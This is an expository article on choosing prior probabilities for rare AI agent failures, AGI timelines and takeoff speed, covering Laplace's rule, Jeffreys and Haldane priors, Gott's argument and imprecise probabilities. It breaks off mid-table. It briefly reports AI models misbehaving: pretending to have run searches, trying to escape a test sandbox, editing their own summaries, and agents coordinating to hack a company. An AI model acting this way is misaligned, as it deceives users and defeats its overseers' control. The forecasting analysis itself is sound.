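# Setting and judging prior probabilities for rare AI failures, sudden capability jumps and AI timelines

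## What is being forecast and the vocabulary needed

A prior probability, or prior, is the probability that someone gives to a claim before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. Every forecast starts from one, even if the forecaster doesn't write it down. In everyday forecasting, the prior soon stops mattering because there are long records of events such as weather or car accidents. But some of the events that matter most in forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have never happened, or have happened too rarely for anyone to estimate their frequency from the record, so the final probability depends heavily on the prior.

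Four quantities come up again and again, and each is easiest to grasp as a question.

- What is the chance of at least one serious failure, such as an agent deleting a company's main database, in the next million runs? An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and a run is one attempt at one task.
- What is the chance that some chosen measure of AI capability will, before 2030, make a jump that would have taken ten years at its earlier pace? Forecasters call this a discontinuity and size it in years. A measure that used to double every year and then rises sixteenfold at a stroke has jumped four years ahead.
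- In what year will AGI (artificial general intelligence) arrive, meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost?
- Once AGI exists, how long will it take to get from there to systems far stronger than any human? This is a question about takeoff speed.

### Why a count of past cases does not settle them

Counting failures works fairly well when a failure is common and the system changes little. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies to forecast the share after release. Across 60 such forecasts, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

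Tests can easily miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that an event with probability *p* takes about 1/*p* ordinary runs to appear once. A one-in-a-billion failure would therefore take about a billion test runs to observe, but it would keep happening if a billion people were running agents. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

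Systems also change from one version to the next. With GPT-5.1, a new misbehaviour appeared in ChatGPT traffic, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A count of failures in earlier models would not have predicted it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a post from December 2026, acknowledges that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next.

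The conditions may also be new. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between their simulated setting and the live one, which better engineering could probably remove. Engineering will help less with a model that receives tools or permissions no earlier model had, because no old conversation contains the situations it will encounter.

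For AGI, and for whatever comes after it, there is nothing to count. The tally of past AGIs is zero.

### Probability as a degree of belief

If probability meant only long-run frequency, several of the four questions would have no answer. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, illustrate the problem with a horse race. Odds of 3 to 1 against a horse amount to a probability of 0.25, but that doesn't mean the horse has won a quarter of its races. Counting only races on the same track, against the same rivals, in the same weather and with the horse at the same age would soon leave no races to count. The difficulty of choosing which past cases to count is called the reference-class problem, and it is much worse for AGI.

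The alternative is to treat a probability as a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone with certain information expects the event. Two people may then hold different probabilities without either making a mistake. In another of Rathmanner and Hutter's examples, two people draw balls from the same urn, putting each ball back. One draws 50 white and 20 black, and the other draws 30 white and 40 black. The first will estimate the ratio of white to black balls at about 5 to 2 and the second at about 3 to 4, and both estimates are reasonable given what each person has seen.

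Some beliefs are still better than others. According to what philosophers call the Dutch book argument, someone whose probabilities break the standard rules will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that this argument is not rigorous, since people's bets do not always reflect their beliefs, as when poker players bluff. They rely instead on Cox's 1946 theorem, which derives the same rules from requirements on consistent reasoning. The rules govern how a belief should change with new evidence but provide much less guidance on what the initial belief should be.

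The rule for the move is Bayes's theorem. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*,

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*).

Here P(*H*) is the prior. P(*E* | *H*) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(*H* | *E*) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Dividing by P(*E*), the overall probability of the evidence, makes the posteriors of the rival hypotheses add up to one.

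In a simplified example, an agent fails in either 1 in 100 runs or 1 in 10,000. A tester who has no idea which rate is correct gives each a prior of 50 percent, then watches 200 runs without a failure. The likelihood of that record is 0.99^200, or about 0.13, if the true rate is 1 in 100, and about 0.98 if it is 1 in 10,000. The posterior for the higher rate is therefore 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.98), or about 12 percent, and the chance that the next run fails is roughly 1 in 775. A colleague who saw the same 200 runs but started with a prior of 10 percent on the higher rate would end with a posterior of 1.5 percent and a chance of roughly 1 in 4,000 that the next run fails, about a fifth of the tester's estimate.

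The gap is larger for the million-run question. Suppose the two candidate rates are 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million. Two hundred clean runs are almost certain under either rate, so the likelihoods are practically equal and the posterior is practically the same as the prior. But over a million runs, the first rate gives a 63 percent chance of at least one failure and the second gives 1 percent. The tester's forecast for a million runs will therefore depend almost entirely on the prior.

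### Writing down beliefs about a rate

Two candidate rates are too few for real use, since a failure rate *θ* could be anything from 0 to 1. A common way to spread belief over the whole range is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

*θ*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *θ*)^(*b*−1).

Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set the shape of a beta distribution. The average failure rate is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and the larger *a* + *b* is, the more tightly the distribution concentrates around that average. The distribution is easy to update because each failure adds one to *a* and each clean run adds one to *b*.

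With *a* = *b* = 1, the distribution is flat and treats every rate as equally plausible. After 200 runs without a failure, *b* is 201 and the average has fallen from 1 in 2 to 1 in 202, which matches Laplace's rule of succession. If the prior were instead *a* = 1 and *b* = 999, the same runs would lower the average only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,200.

A beta distribution cannot express the belief that a system might never fail, because it gives zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, describes the same difficulty at the other extreme in Laplace's sunrise problem, where no number of sunrises makes it at all probable that the sun will rise forever. The statistician Harold Jeffreys avoided this in 1939 by assigning half of the prior probability to "always". Costa objects that nothing in the data determines how large that share should be, which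 seems right. The beta distribution's limitation may not matter much for AI agents, though, because Yang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that alignment training can leave small but nonzero failure probabilities.

### Hazard rates and exposure

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next unit of time or use, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is a constant *h* per unit, the chance of at least one event in *n* units is

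1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

For example, a constant hazard of 3 percent a year for AGI would give a 26 percent chance that it arrives within ten years. The hazard can change over time, and most people would expect it to for AGI.

The probability of an AI failure differs from query to query. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that an output sampled from it shows a specified behaviour. They therefore calculate the chance of at least one such output in *n* queries as 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*), instead of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A thousand queries at 1 in 10,000 each give a total risk of about 10 percent. Adding one query with an elicitation probability of one half raises the total to 55 percent, so an average over typical queries can badly understate the risk.

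A hazard means little until someone says what it is a hazard *per*. Here is a single agent with a failure rate of one in a million per run, used at three different volumes:

| Runs per day | Runs per year | Chance of at least one failure in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,650 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 365,000 | 31% |
| 100,000 | 36.5 million | practically certain, with 36 or 37 expected |

"One in a million" and "practically certain" can describe the same system. (The table treats runs as independent and the rate as known. If every copy of the agent shares an undiscovered flaw, failures will tend to arrive together.)

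News coverage of AI incidents often leaves out the exposure. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour. Mills also noted that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage can produce a very large count. One also can't simply multiply a published percentage by the number of runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its secure test environment in 1.5 percent of certain runs, but Anthropic had built those runs so that the task was impossible without escaping. Counts with no denominator are just as hard to use. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI disclosed, among other cases, 27 instances of a model editing the summaries it worked from, and warned that such reports do not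 reflect how often misalignment occurs.

### Stating the event and the horizon

A usable forecast therefore needs a stated unit of exposure, an event that two people would recognise in the same way, and a horizon, which is the date or amount of use at which the question closes.

Defining the event is difficult, even for failures. In one episode that Mills describes, hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board and hacked an outside company. This counts as one failure if the unit is the incident and hundreds if the unit is the agent. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) aim to bound the chance that the next run shows a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. They first need a rule for which outputs count as failures, a rule for when a failure is new rather than a repeat, and a fixed distribution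 of tasks that represents real use. The chance of a new kind of failure also differs from the chance of a *serious* failure, because an agent that has no new ways to fail could still repeat a serious one, such as deleting a database every week.

The definition of AGI can change the forecast date of its arrival by decades. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date of 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined AGI. The wording of a survey question also shifts answers in other ways. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi complains that people who exchange "timelines" are often talking about different milestones.

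A better-specified example came in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define the milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. If "probably" means 60 percent given that condition, and there is a 25 percent chance of a slowdown that rules out 2027, the unconditional probability is 45 percent. thezvi puts the chance of reaching the same milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and presents this as a disagreement. It may well be one, but thezvi attaches no such condition, so part of the gap could come from the chance of a deliberate slowdown rather than from different views about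 AI.

Takeoff speed has a further problem, because people measure it on two scales, one of which is elapsed time. The research group AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's division into slow takeoffs (decades or centuries), moderate ones (months or years) and fast ones (minutes to days). A forecaster who uses elapsed time has to say when a takeoff starts and ends. The AI Futures Project measures from an "automated coder", which could replace an AI project's whole coding staff, to superintelligence, which would be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Using that definition, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30 percent chance of a takeoff shorter than one year and a 60 percent chance of one shorter than three. The figures would be different if the takeoff were measured from AGI.

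The other scale is economic growth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has sustained.

The two scales can classify the same future differently. Suppose AI takes eight years to get from automated coding to superintelligence, and world output grows at its usual rate of about 3 percent a year for the first seven, then doubles in the eighth. This takeoff is gradual in calendar time but not slow by Christiano's test, because output did not complete a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling began. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives a reason to expect something like this: AI could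 improve steadily but remain too small a part of the economy to affect output noticeably until it is close to transforming the economy. A probability of "slow takeoff" is therefore of little use to a reader who does not know which test the forecaster meant.

### Where the starting number comes from

Once the question is fixed, the forecaster needs a prior, which usually comes from one of four sources. An argument from symmetry gives equal probability to possibilities that there is no reason to distinguish, like the faces of a die. A forecaster who claims ignorance picks a distribution, such as the flat beta, meant to carry no information beyond the form of the question. A forecaster who reasons by analogy uses a frequency from past cases that look similar, such as earlier technologies that people worked on for decades. Expert judgement means asking people who know the field for their probabilities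 and combining them.

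## Choosing a prior from symmetry or ignorance

The oldest way to set a prior without data is the argument from symmetry, which philosophers call the principle of indifference. If a prize is behind one of three doors and nothing favours any of them, each door gets a probability of one third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) traces the name to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who was critical of the principle. People apply it when their evidence is evenly balanced, as with a die that looks the same from every side, and when they have no evidence at all. The encyclopedia suggests that this second case may never happen outside artificial examples.

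An unknown failure rate has no symmetry like that of a die's six matching faces, so any symmetry has to come from the forecaster. Zabell (1989) goes further in *The Rule of Succession* and concludes that alternatives are equally probable only when someone judges them to be so. That seems right, so anyone offered an "ignorance prior" (a prior meant to express ignorance) should ask what it treats as symmetric.

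### The rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace applied indifference to the rate itself. His rule of succession concerns a series of trials, each with the same unknown probability *θ* of bringing some event. Statisticians call the event a success even if it is a disaster. Laplace took every value of *θ* between 0 and 1 to be equally likely at the start. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the next trial then succeeds with probability

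(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

To see why, drop a marker at random onto a line of length 1 and let *θ* be its distance from the left end. Each trial drops another random point, which counts as a success if it lands to the left of the marker. After *n* trials, the marker and the *n* points divide the line into *n* + 2 gaps. All of them fell in the same way, so someone who knows only their order should think the next point equally likely to land in any gap. If *s* points fell to the left of the marker, *s* + 1 of the gaps are on that side, so the probability that the next trial succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Calculus gives the same answer if we divide the integral of *θ*^(*s*+1) × (1 − *θ*)^(*n*−*s*) from 0 to 1 by the integral of *θ*^*s* × (1 − *θ*)^(*n*−*s*) over the same range.

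Laplace assumed that the sun had risen on each of the past 1,826,213 days, or 5,000 years, and put the odds that it would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. Critics have mocked the figure ever since, but as Zabell points out, Laplace immediately added that the odds would be far greater for anyone who understood what causes days and seasons. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on the subject in 1764, had likewise warned that such calculations "suppose a previous total ignorance of nature".

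The rule needs two assumptions. The first is that the order of the results carries no information, so a record with two early failures is as probable as one with two late failures. Statisticians call such trials exchangeable. Trials of a system that its developers keep changing are not exchangeable. The second assumption is that every possible number of successes is equally likely beforehand. In *N* trials the count can be anything from 0 to *N*, so each count has a prior probability of 1/(*N* + 1).

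Zabell calls this the rule's "hidden baggage". A forecaster with a flat prior thinks, before seeing a single run, that the chance of an agent completing a million runs without a failure is about one in a million. That is a strong opinion to hold about an untested agent. It also affects long forecasts after a good record. If the event has not happened in *n* trials, the chance that it also fails to happen in the next *z* is

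(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *z* + 1),

so a clean record is only about as likely as not to double in length. After Laplace's 5,000 years of sunrises, the chance of 4,000 more years without a miss comes out at 56 percent.

The blog post *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that a flat prior gives a success rate between 0 and 0.0001 the same probability as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Many real processes succeed only in rare edge cases, but it is hard to think of any that succeed almost exactly 34.56 percent of the time.

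### Half a virtual success

The "+1" in Laplace's formula adds an imaginary success to the record, which forecasters call a virtual success. The "+2" counts that success and one virtual failure. Harold Jeffreys, the statistician who assigned a share of the prior to "always", proposed a different default in 1946 that adds half a success and half a failure.

Jeffreys wanted forecasts that did not depend on the scale used for the unknown rate. One forecaster might think in terms of the rate *θ*, another in terms of its square root and a third in terms of the odds *θ*/(1 − *θ*). A distribution that is flat on one of these scales is not flat on the others, so three people who each claimed ignorance would disagree. Jeffreys made the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data can tell a rate from its near neighbours. For yes-or-no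 trials this gives a density proportional to 1/√(*θ*(1 − *θ*)), the beta distribution with *a* = *b* = ½, and a forecast of

(*s* + ½) / (*n* + 1).

Jeffreys' method for choosing a prior leads to the same forecasts whatever scale is used for the event's rate. Compared with the flat prior, the Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 1. After ten trials without the event, it gives a 4.5 percent chance of the event on the next trial, compared with 8.3 percent under Laplace's rule.

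Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, doubt both priors because of this disagreement, since each is meant to express ignorance and the data are the same. Data compression also provides some practical evidence against any universal default. Ristad (1995), in *A Natural Law of Succession*, discusses rules that add *λ* virtual observations of each possible outcome, with *λ* = 1 for Laplace and *λ* = ½ for Jeffreys. For programs predicting the next symbol in a file, the best *λ* ranged from 1 for compiled computer code down to 1/32 for English prose.

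### A lump of probability on "never"

Laplace's prior and Jeffreys's prior both give zero probability to the hypothesis that an event can't happen. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a remedy in 1932, which *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) reconstructs. It differs from what statisticians call the "Haldane prior", a beta distribution with *a* = *b* = 0. Haldane originally asked whether a general law always holds, but the same mathematics applies to an event that may never occur.

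Put half of the prior on "never" and spread the other half evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. If "never" is true, *n* trials without the event are certain. If it is false, their probability is 1/(*n* + 1). So *n* clean trials multiply the odds in favour of "never" by *n* + 1, and its probability rises from 1/2 to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the event to happen on the next trial, "never" has to be false, which has probability 1/(*n* + 2), and the event then has to occur, which has probability 1/(*n* + 2) by Laplace's rule. Multiplying the two gives

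1 / (*n* + 2)².

After ten clean trials, the chance that the next one fails is 1 in 144 under Haldane's rule and 1 in 12 under Laplace's. The gap widens over longer horizons. Wagenmakers and colleagues calculate that the chance of eleven more clean trials is 23/24 under Haldane's rule and 1/2 under Laplace's.

Most of that reassurance comes from the lump of prior probability on "never". If that lump is a share *q* of the prior, the chance of the event on the next trial is (1 − *q*) / ((*n* + 2)(*nq* + 1)) after *n* clean trials. With ten clean trials, that is 3.8 percent for *q* = 10 percent, 0.7 percent for *q* = 50 percent and 0.08 percent for *q* = 90 percent. Costa's objection that nothing in the data determines the share therefore matters a lot. Symmetry doesn't determine it either, because the fact that there are two possibilities, "never" and "sometimes", no more justifies giving each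 one half than it would for the sun rising or not rising.

Experience with similar processes can justify a lump of prior probability. Ristad assumes that a source is as likely to use only one of its available symbols as two, three or any other number of them. With two possible symbols, this puts half of the prior on one of them never appearing. The resulting rule is as confident in the next sunrise after 1,911 days as Laplace's rule is after 1,826,213. In Ristad's tests it also compressed files much better than four methods then in use. Real files often leave out part of the alphabet, so the assumption was true of that domain. The whole King James Bible, for example, contains only 66 distinct characters. The blog post's prior puts 10 percent of its weight on processes that always or never succeed and divides the rest among a flat distribution, simple fractions and a wide spread of very high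 and very low rates. After 12 successes in 12 trials, it makes the next success about 98 percent likely, against about 93 percent from Laplace's rule. The author chose those weights by intuition.

### Maximum entropy

Sometimes a forecaster knows an average and little else. The physicist Edwin Jaynes championed the principle of maximum entropy for such cases: among all the distributions that fit what is known, choose the one with the largest value of

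−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*.

This quantity, the entropy, is larger the more evenly the probability is spread. With a finite list of outcomes and no other knowledge, entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, so the principle of indifference is a special case of maximizing entropy. When more is known, the method departs from equal probabilities only as far as the known facts require, and it treats everything they leave open as symmetric.

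A forecaster may know only, from reliable records, that a type of event takes 20 years to arrive on average. The maximum-entropy distribution of waiting times with that average has a constant hazard of about 5 percent a year, which gives a 39 percent chance of an event within ten years. If ten years pass without an event, the chance for the next ten is still 39 percent, because the hazard is fixed in advance and does not fall with experience. The forecast is therefore only as reliable as the 20-year average.

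The method also cannot give a flat distribution over an infinite list of outcomes, because equal probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the forecaster must then add a constraint from outside the method, and there is no general theory of which one to use. For a continuous quantity such as time, the answer also depends on the scale. The 39 percent figure comes from treating equal stretches of time as symmetric, and treating equal *ratios* of time as symmetric would give a different distribution.

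### Earthquakes and the choice of trial

Laplace's rule needs a count of trials, but many forecasts concern an event that could occur at any moment. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate the problem with a story about two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake in ten years of observation. The local architects want to know the chance of another ten years without one.

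Ada, the chief seismologist, treats the decade as one trial. With no successes in one trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next is 1/3, so the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3. Her assistant Byron counts ten trials of a year each. He has to multiply the chances of ten further quiet years, updating after each one:

11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21.

If they cut the decade into *N* trials, the answer would be (*N* + 1)/(2*N* + 1).

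| Length of a trial | Trials in ten years | Prior chance of a quiet decade | Chance of another, after one quiet decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decade | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 (67%) |
| Year | 10 | 1/11 | 11/21 (52%) |
| Month | 120 | 1/121 | 121/241 (50.2%) |
| Shrinking towards zero | no limit | tends to 0 | tends to 1/2 |

The third column shows why Ada and Byron disagree despite having the same data. Neither meant to express an opinion about earthquakes by choosing a unit, but a flat prior over the chance of an earthquake per decade is a different belief from a flat prior over the chance per year. Before the observations began, Ada gave a decade without an earthquake a 1 in 2 chance, while Byron gave it 1 in 11.

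To remove the choice, Sevilla and Erdil let earthquakes arrive at an unknown average rate *λ* per unit of time, with the chance of none in a period *t* equal to e^(−*λt*). This is a Poisson process. They then look for a prior density *f*(*λ*) that stays the same when someone changes the unit, say from years to months. Changing the unit multiplies every rate by some constant *c*, so the requirement is

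*c* × *f*(*cλ*) = *f*(*λ*) for every *c*.

Setting *λ* = 1 gives *f*(*c*) = *f*(1)/*c*, so the density must be proportional to 1/*λ*. This scale-invariant prior gives every tenfold range the same weight, so a rate between 0.001 and 0.01 a year is as likely as one between 0.1 and 1.

There is no end to the tenfold ranges in either direction, so the total weight is infinite and the prior is not a true probability distribution. Statisticians call such a prior improper and use it anyway if the data can repair it. With *S* events in an observation period *T*, Bayes's theorem gives a posterior density proportional to *λ*^(*S*−1) × e^(−*λT*). Averaging e^(−*λt*) over that posterior gives the chance of no event in a further period *t*:

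(1 + *t*/*T*)^(−*S*).

This works when at least one event is on record. With none, the exponent is zero and the chance of no further event is 1, so we would conclude from even a few hours without an earthquake that earthquakes never happen. This is because the 1/*λ* prior puts infinite weight on rates close to zero. A quiet period rules out only high rates, so the rates near zero keep that weight until the first earthquake is recorded.

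Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to add one virtual success, which gives their time-invariant rule:

(1 + *t*/*T*)^(−(*S*+1)).

For the seismologists, *S* = 0 and *t* = *T*, so the answer is 1/2 whatever the unit of time. Laplace's rule approaches the same value as its trials get shorter. Sevilla and Erdil obtain the same formula for *S* = 0 from a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory that gives simpler computer programs a higher prior probability. They recommend adding the virtual success for every value of *S*, because adding it only when *S* = 0 would lead to the same forecast after no events as after one.

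The virtual success, however, multiplies the prior by *λ*, which turns 1/*λ* into a flat prior over the rate and removes most of the weight on low rates. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the rule makes low rates artificially unlikely and that its forecasts are "aggressive". Half a virtual success would also make the rule independent of the unit, and this is what Jeffreys's recipe gives for a Poisson rate. The chance of another quiet decade would then be 1/√2, or 71 percent.

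In Sevilla and Erdil's example from Chile, the choice of ignorance prior mattered with two or three events but hardly mattered with 14. In mid-2022, they used the last three Chilean earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, in 2010, 2014 and 2015, to estimate the chance of no more before 2030. The observation period began with the 2010 earthquake, so that earthquake could not count as evidence, which left two events in 12 years. The scale-invariant prior then gives (12/19.5)², or 38 percent. Adding the virtual success that their general advice calls for raises the exponent to 3 and lowers the chance to 23 percent. With all 14 such earthquakes since 1906, the two figures are 44 and 42 percent.

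Sevilla and Erdil also warn against using the rule when the forecast period is much longer than the observation period. If a new bridge has stood for one day, the rule gives it a 99.7 percent chance of collapsing within the next year.

### Gott's random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at the same formula without a prior over rates. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old, and he assumed that there was nothing special about the moment of his visit. If so, the fraction of the Wall's total life that had passed was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. There was a 50 percent chance that this fraction lay between one quarter and three quarters, which would mean that the Wall's remaining life was between a third of its age and three times its age. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50 percent chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24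 more years. It came down 20 years later.

Gott (1993) published the argument in *Nature* with the stricter confidence level of 95 percent, at which the future lasts between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. Stonehenge was then about 3,868 years old, so its predicted future ranges widely, from 99 years to about 150,000.

If something has lasted for a time *T*, it will last at least *t* longer whenever the fraction already elapsed is at most *T*/(*T* + *t*). Since the fraction is uniform, this is also the probability:

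*T*/(*T* + *t*) = (1 + *t*/*T*)^(−1).

Gott's formula is the same as the time-invariant rule with no events. The fall of the Wall corresponds to the first earthquake, and Gott's assumption about the moment of observation corresponds to the virtual success. Two quite different notions of ignorance lead to the same formula, which is some reason to use it as a default but doesn't make it right for any given case.

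Gott later checked the argument against the 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared. In *Space Longevity*, he reports that 94.55 percent of them stayed in office for a time within the argument's 95 percent range, with one case undecided. This is good evidence that the date was not special for world leaders as a group. It is much weaker evidence about any one leader, because a forecaster would usually know something about that leader's age, health or next election. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves objects that Gott's proposal has a grain of truth but lacks the universal predictive power claimed for it. For example, Gott's formula gives a 90-year-old an even chance of living to 180, which is not believable given what we know about human lifespans. The argument is useful only when the age of a thing is nearly all that anyone knows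 about how long such things last.

### The cube factory

Ada and Byron's quarrel illustrates a general objection to indifference. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a simple version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. What is the probability that a cube has a side of at most half a foot?

If every side length up to 1 foot is equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. A cube with a side of half a foot has a face area of a quarter of a square foot, so if every face area up to 1 square foot is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. The same cube has a volume of an eighth of a cubic foot, so a uniform distribution over volume gives 1/8. All three calculations describe the same factory, and the customer has no reason to favour length over area or volume.

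A forecaster who puts a flat prior on a failure rate has the same problem as the customer. The failure rate per step, the failure rate per run and the average time between failures all describe the same agent, but a flat prior on each gives different probabilities.

Physics gives some reason to think that reasoning alone will not show which possibilities to treat as equally probable. To predict how particles are distributed among the available energy states, physicists treat certain arrangements as equally probable. One way of listing the arrangements works for photons, another works for electrons, and a third, which treats all particles as distinguishable, fits no known particle. Physicists had to learn from experiments which list to use.

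### Jaynes's reply

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, thought that critics had applied indifference in the wrong place. His example was Joseph Bertrand's paradox of 1889. Someone throws a long straw at random onto a circle, and the problem is to find the chance that the chord, the part of the straw inside the circle, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The chance is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is uniform, 1/3 if the angles at which it meets the circumference are uniform, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the circle's area.

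Jaynes observed that the problem does not mention the circle's size or position. If the problem has an answer, that answer must therefore stay the same when the circle shrinks or moves slightly. Uniform angles fail when the circle shrinks, because angles that are uniform for one circle are not uniform for a smaller one inside it, and uniform midpoints fail when the circle moves. Only the first solution passes both tests, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then threw broom straws onto a 5-inch circle on the floor, and the chord lengths from 128 successful throws closely matched the prediction.

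Jaynes called this indifference between *problems* rather than between events. If two people face problems that are the same in every stated respect, they should assign the same probabilities. The same reasoning gives the 1/*λ* prior when the problems differ in their unit of time, such as years or months, instead of the size of the circle.

Drory (2015) disputes that the symmetries settle even Bertrand's problem. How one applies them depends on the process one imagines producing the chords, and each of the three classical answers satisfies Jaynes's requirements under a suitable process. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, also finds Jaynes's solution inadequate. The straws still landed as Jaynes predicted, perhaps because he had described a particular physical process, throwing straws without much skill, and chosen the right symmetries for it.

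Jaynes's approach partly solves the cube problem. A prior proportional to 1/length is also proportional to 1/area when rewritten in terms of area, and likewise for volume, so the three descriptions agree. But the prior needs a smallest cube, because otherwise its weight near zero is infinite. If the smallest side is an eighth of a foot, the probability of a side of at most half a foot is 2/3. If it is 1/1,024 of a foot, the probability is 9/10. The method therefore replaces an arbitrary choice of scale with an arbitrary choice of lower limit, which is at least easier to see and argue about. Jaynes admitted that the method can't solve some problems. For example, he saw no unambiguous way to find the chance that a mixture of wine and water is at least three-quarters wine, given that it is at least half wine.

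### Replies that give up the single number

Another response to the cube is to use an imprecise probability, a set or range of probabilities, when evidence is too thin to single out one number. Someone who knows nothing about the factory could answer "somewhere between 0 and 1" and narrow the range as evidence comes in.

The difficulty is to make the range narrow. If it starts with every possible prior, it never does, because some of those priors are so stubborn that no amount of data will move them. In 1996 Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposed what statisticians call the imprecise Dirichlet model, which limits how stubborn a prior can be. Every prior in the set carries the same amount of imaginary data, *s* observations, but the priors differ over how those observations turned out. If an outcome has occurred *m* times in *N* real trials, its probability on the next trial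 lies between

*m* / (*N* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*) / (*N* + *s*).

The lower figure assumes that none of the *s* imaginary observations showed the outcome, and the upper figure assumes that all of them did. (This *s* is the strength of the priors, not a count of successes.)

In Walley's example, someone who doesn't know which colours of marble are in a bag draws six marbles, one of which is red. Laplace's rule, extended to *k* colours, puts the chance that the next marble is red at 2/(6 + *k*). This is 25 percent if the colours are listed as "red" and "not red", 20 percent if four colours are listed and 12.5 percent if ten are. Walley's range does not depend on how the colours are listed. Lee calculates it as 12.5 to 37.5 percent with *s* = 2.

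The model also resolves the seismologists' disagreement, because with *s* = 1 the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is between 0 and 50 percent whether the trial is a decade, a year or a month. But the lower end stays at zero until the first earthquake, so the model can never support a claim that an unprecedented event has at least some minimum probability. The range also depends on the choice of *s*. With *s* = 2 and yearly trials, the upper end rises to 74 percent. Acting on a range also requires a separate decision rule.

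Martin and colleagues use no prior. For each candidate rate, they calculate the probability that it would produce data that fit it no better than the actual data do. This probability is the rate's "possibility", and it works like the *p*-value in an ordinary significance test. After ten successes in ten trials, the success rates with a possibility above 0.05 run from 0.733 to 1. For ten runs without a failure, this means a failure rate between 0 and about 27 percent.

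Martin and colleagues gain a guarantee that no ignorance prior offers. Whatever the true rate is, their method gives it a possibility of 5 percent or less in at most 5 percent of repeated experiments. The method also distinguishes claims that are compatible with the data from claims that the data support. After ten successes in ten trials, the claim that the success rate is between 0.7 and 0.9 has a possibility of about 0.42 but zero support, because rates closer to 1 explain the record better. When a single estimate is needed, they choose the one that minimises the worst-case expected error, which generally falls between Laplace's estimate and Jeffreys's. The guarantee covers only independent trials with a fixed rate. Martin and colleagues also concede that having no prior knowledge at all is unrealistic, and work on adding partial knowledge is still under way.

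### Which prior suits which state of knowledge

The table shows each method's estimate of the chance of at least one event in the next ten years, given ten years of observation without one.

| What the forecaster knows | Method | Chance of an event in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The years are real trials, the event is possible, and any frequency is as plausible as any other | Flat prior (Laplace) | 48% |
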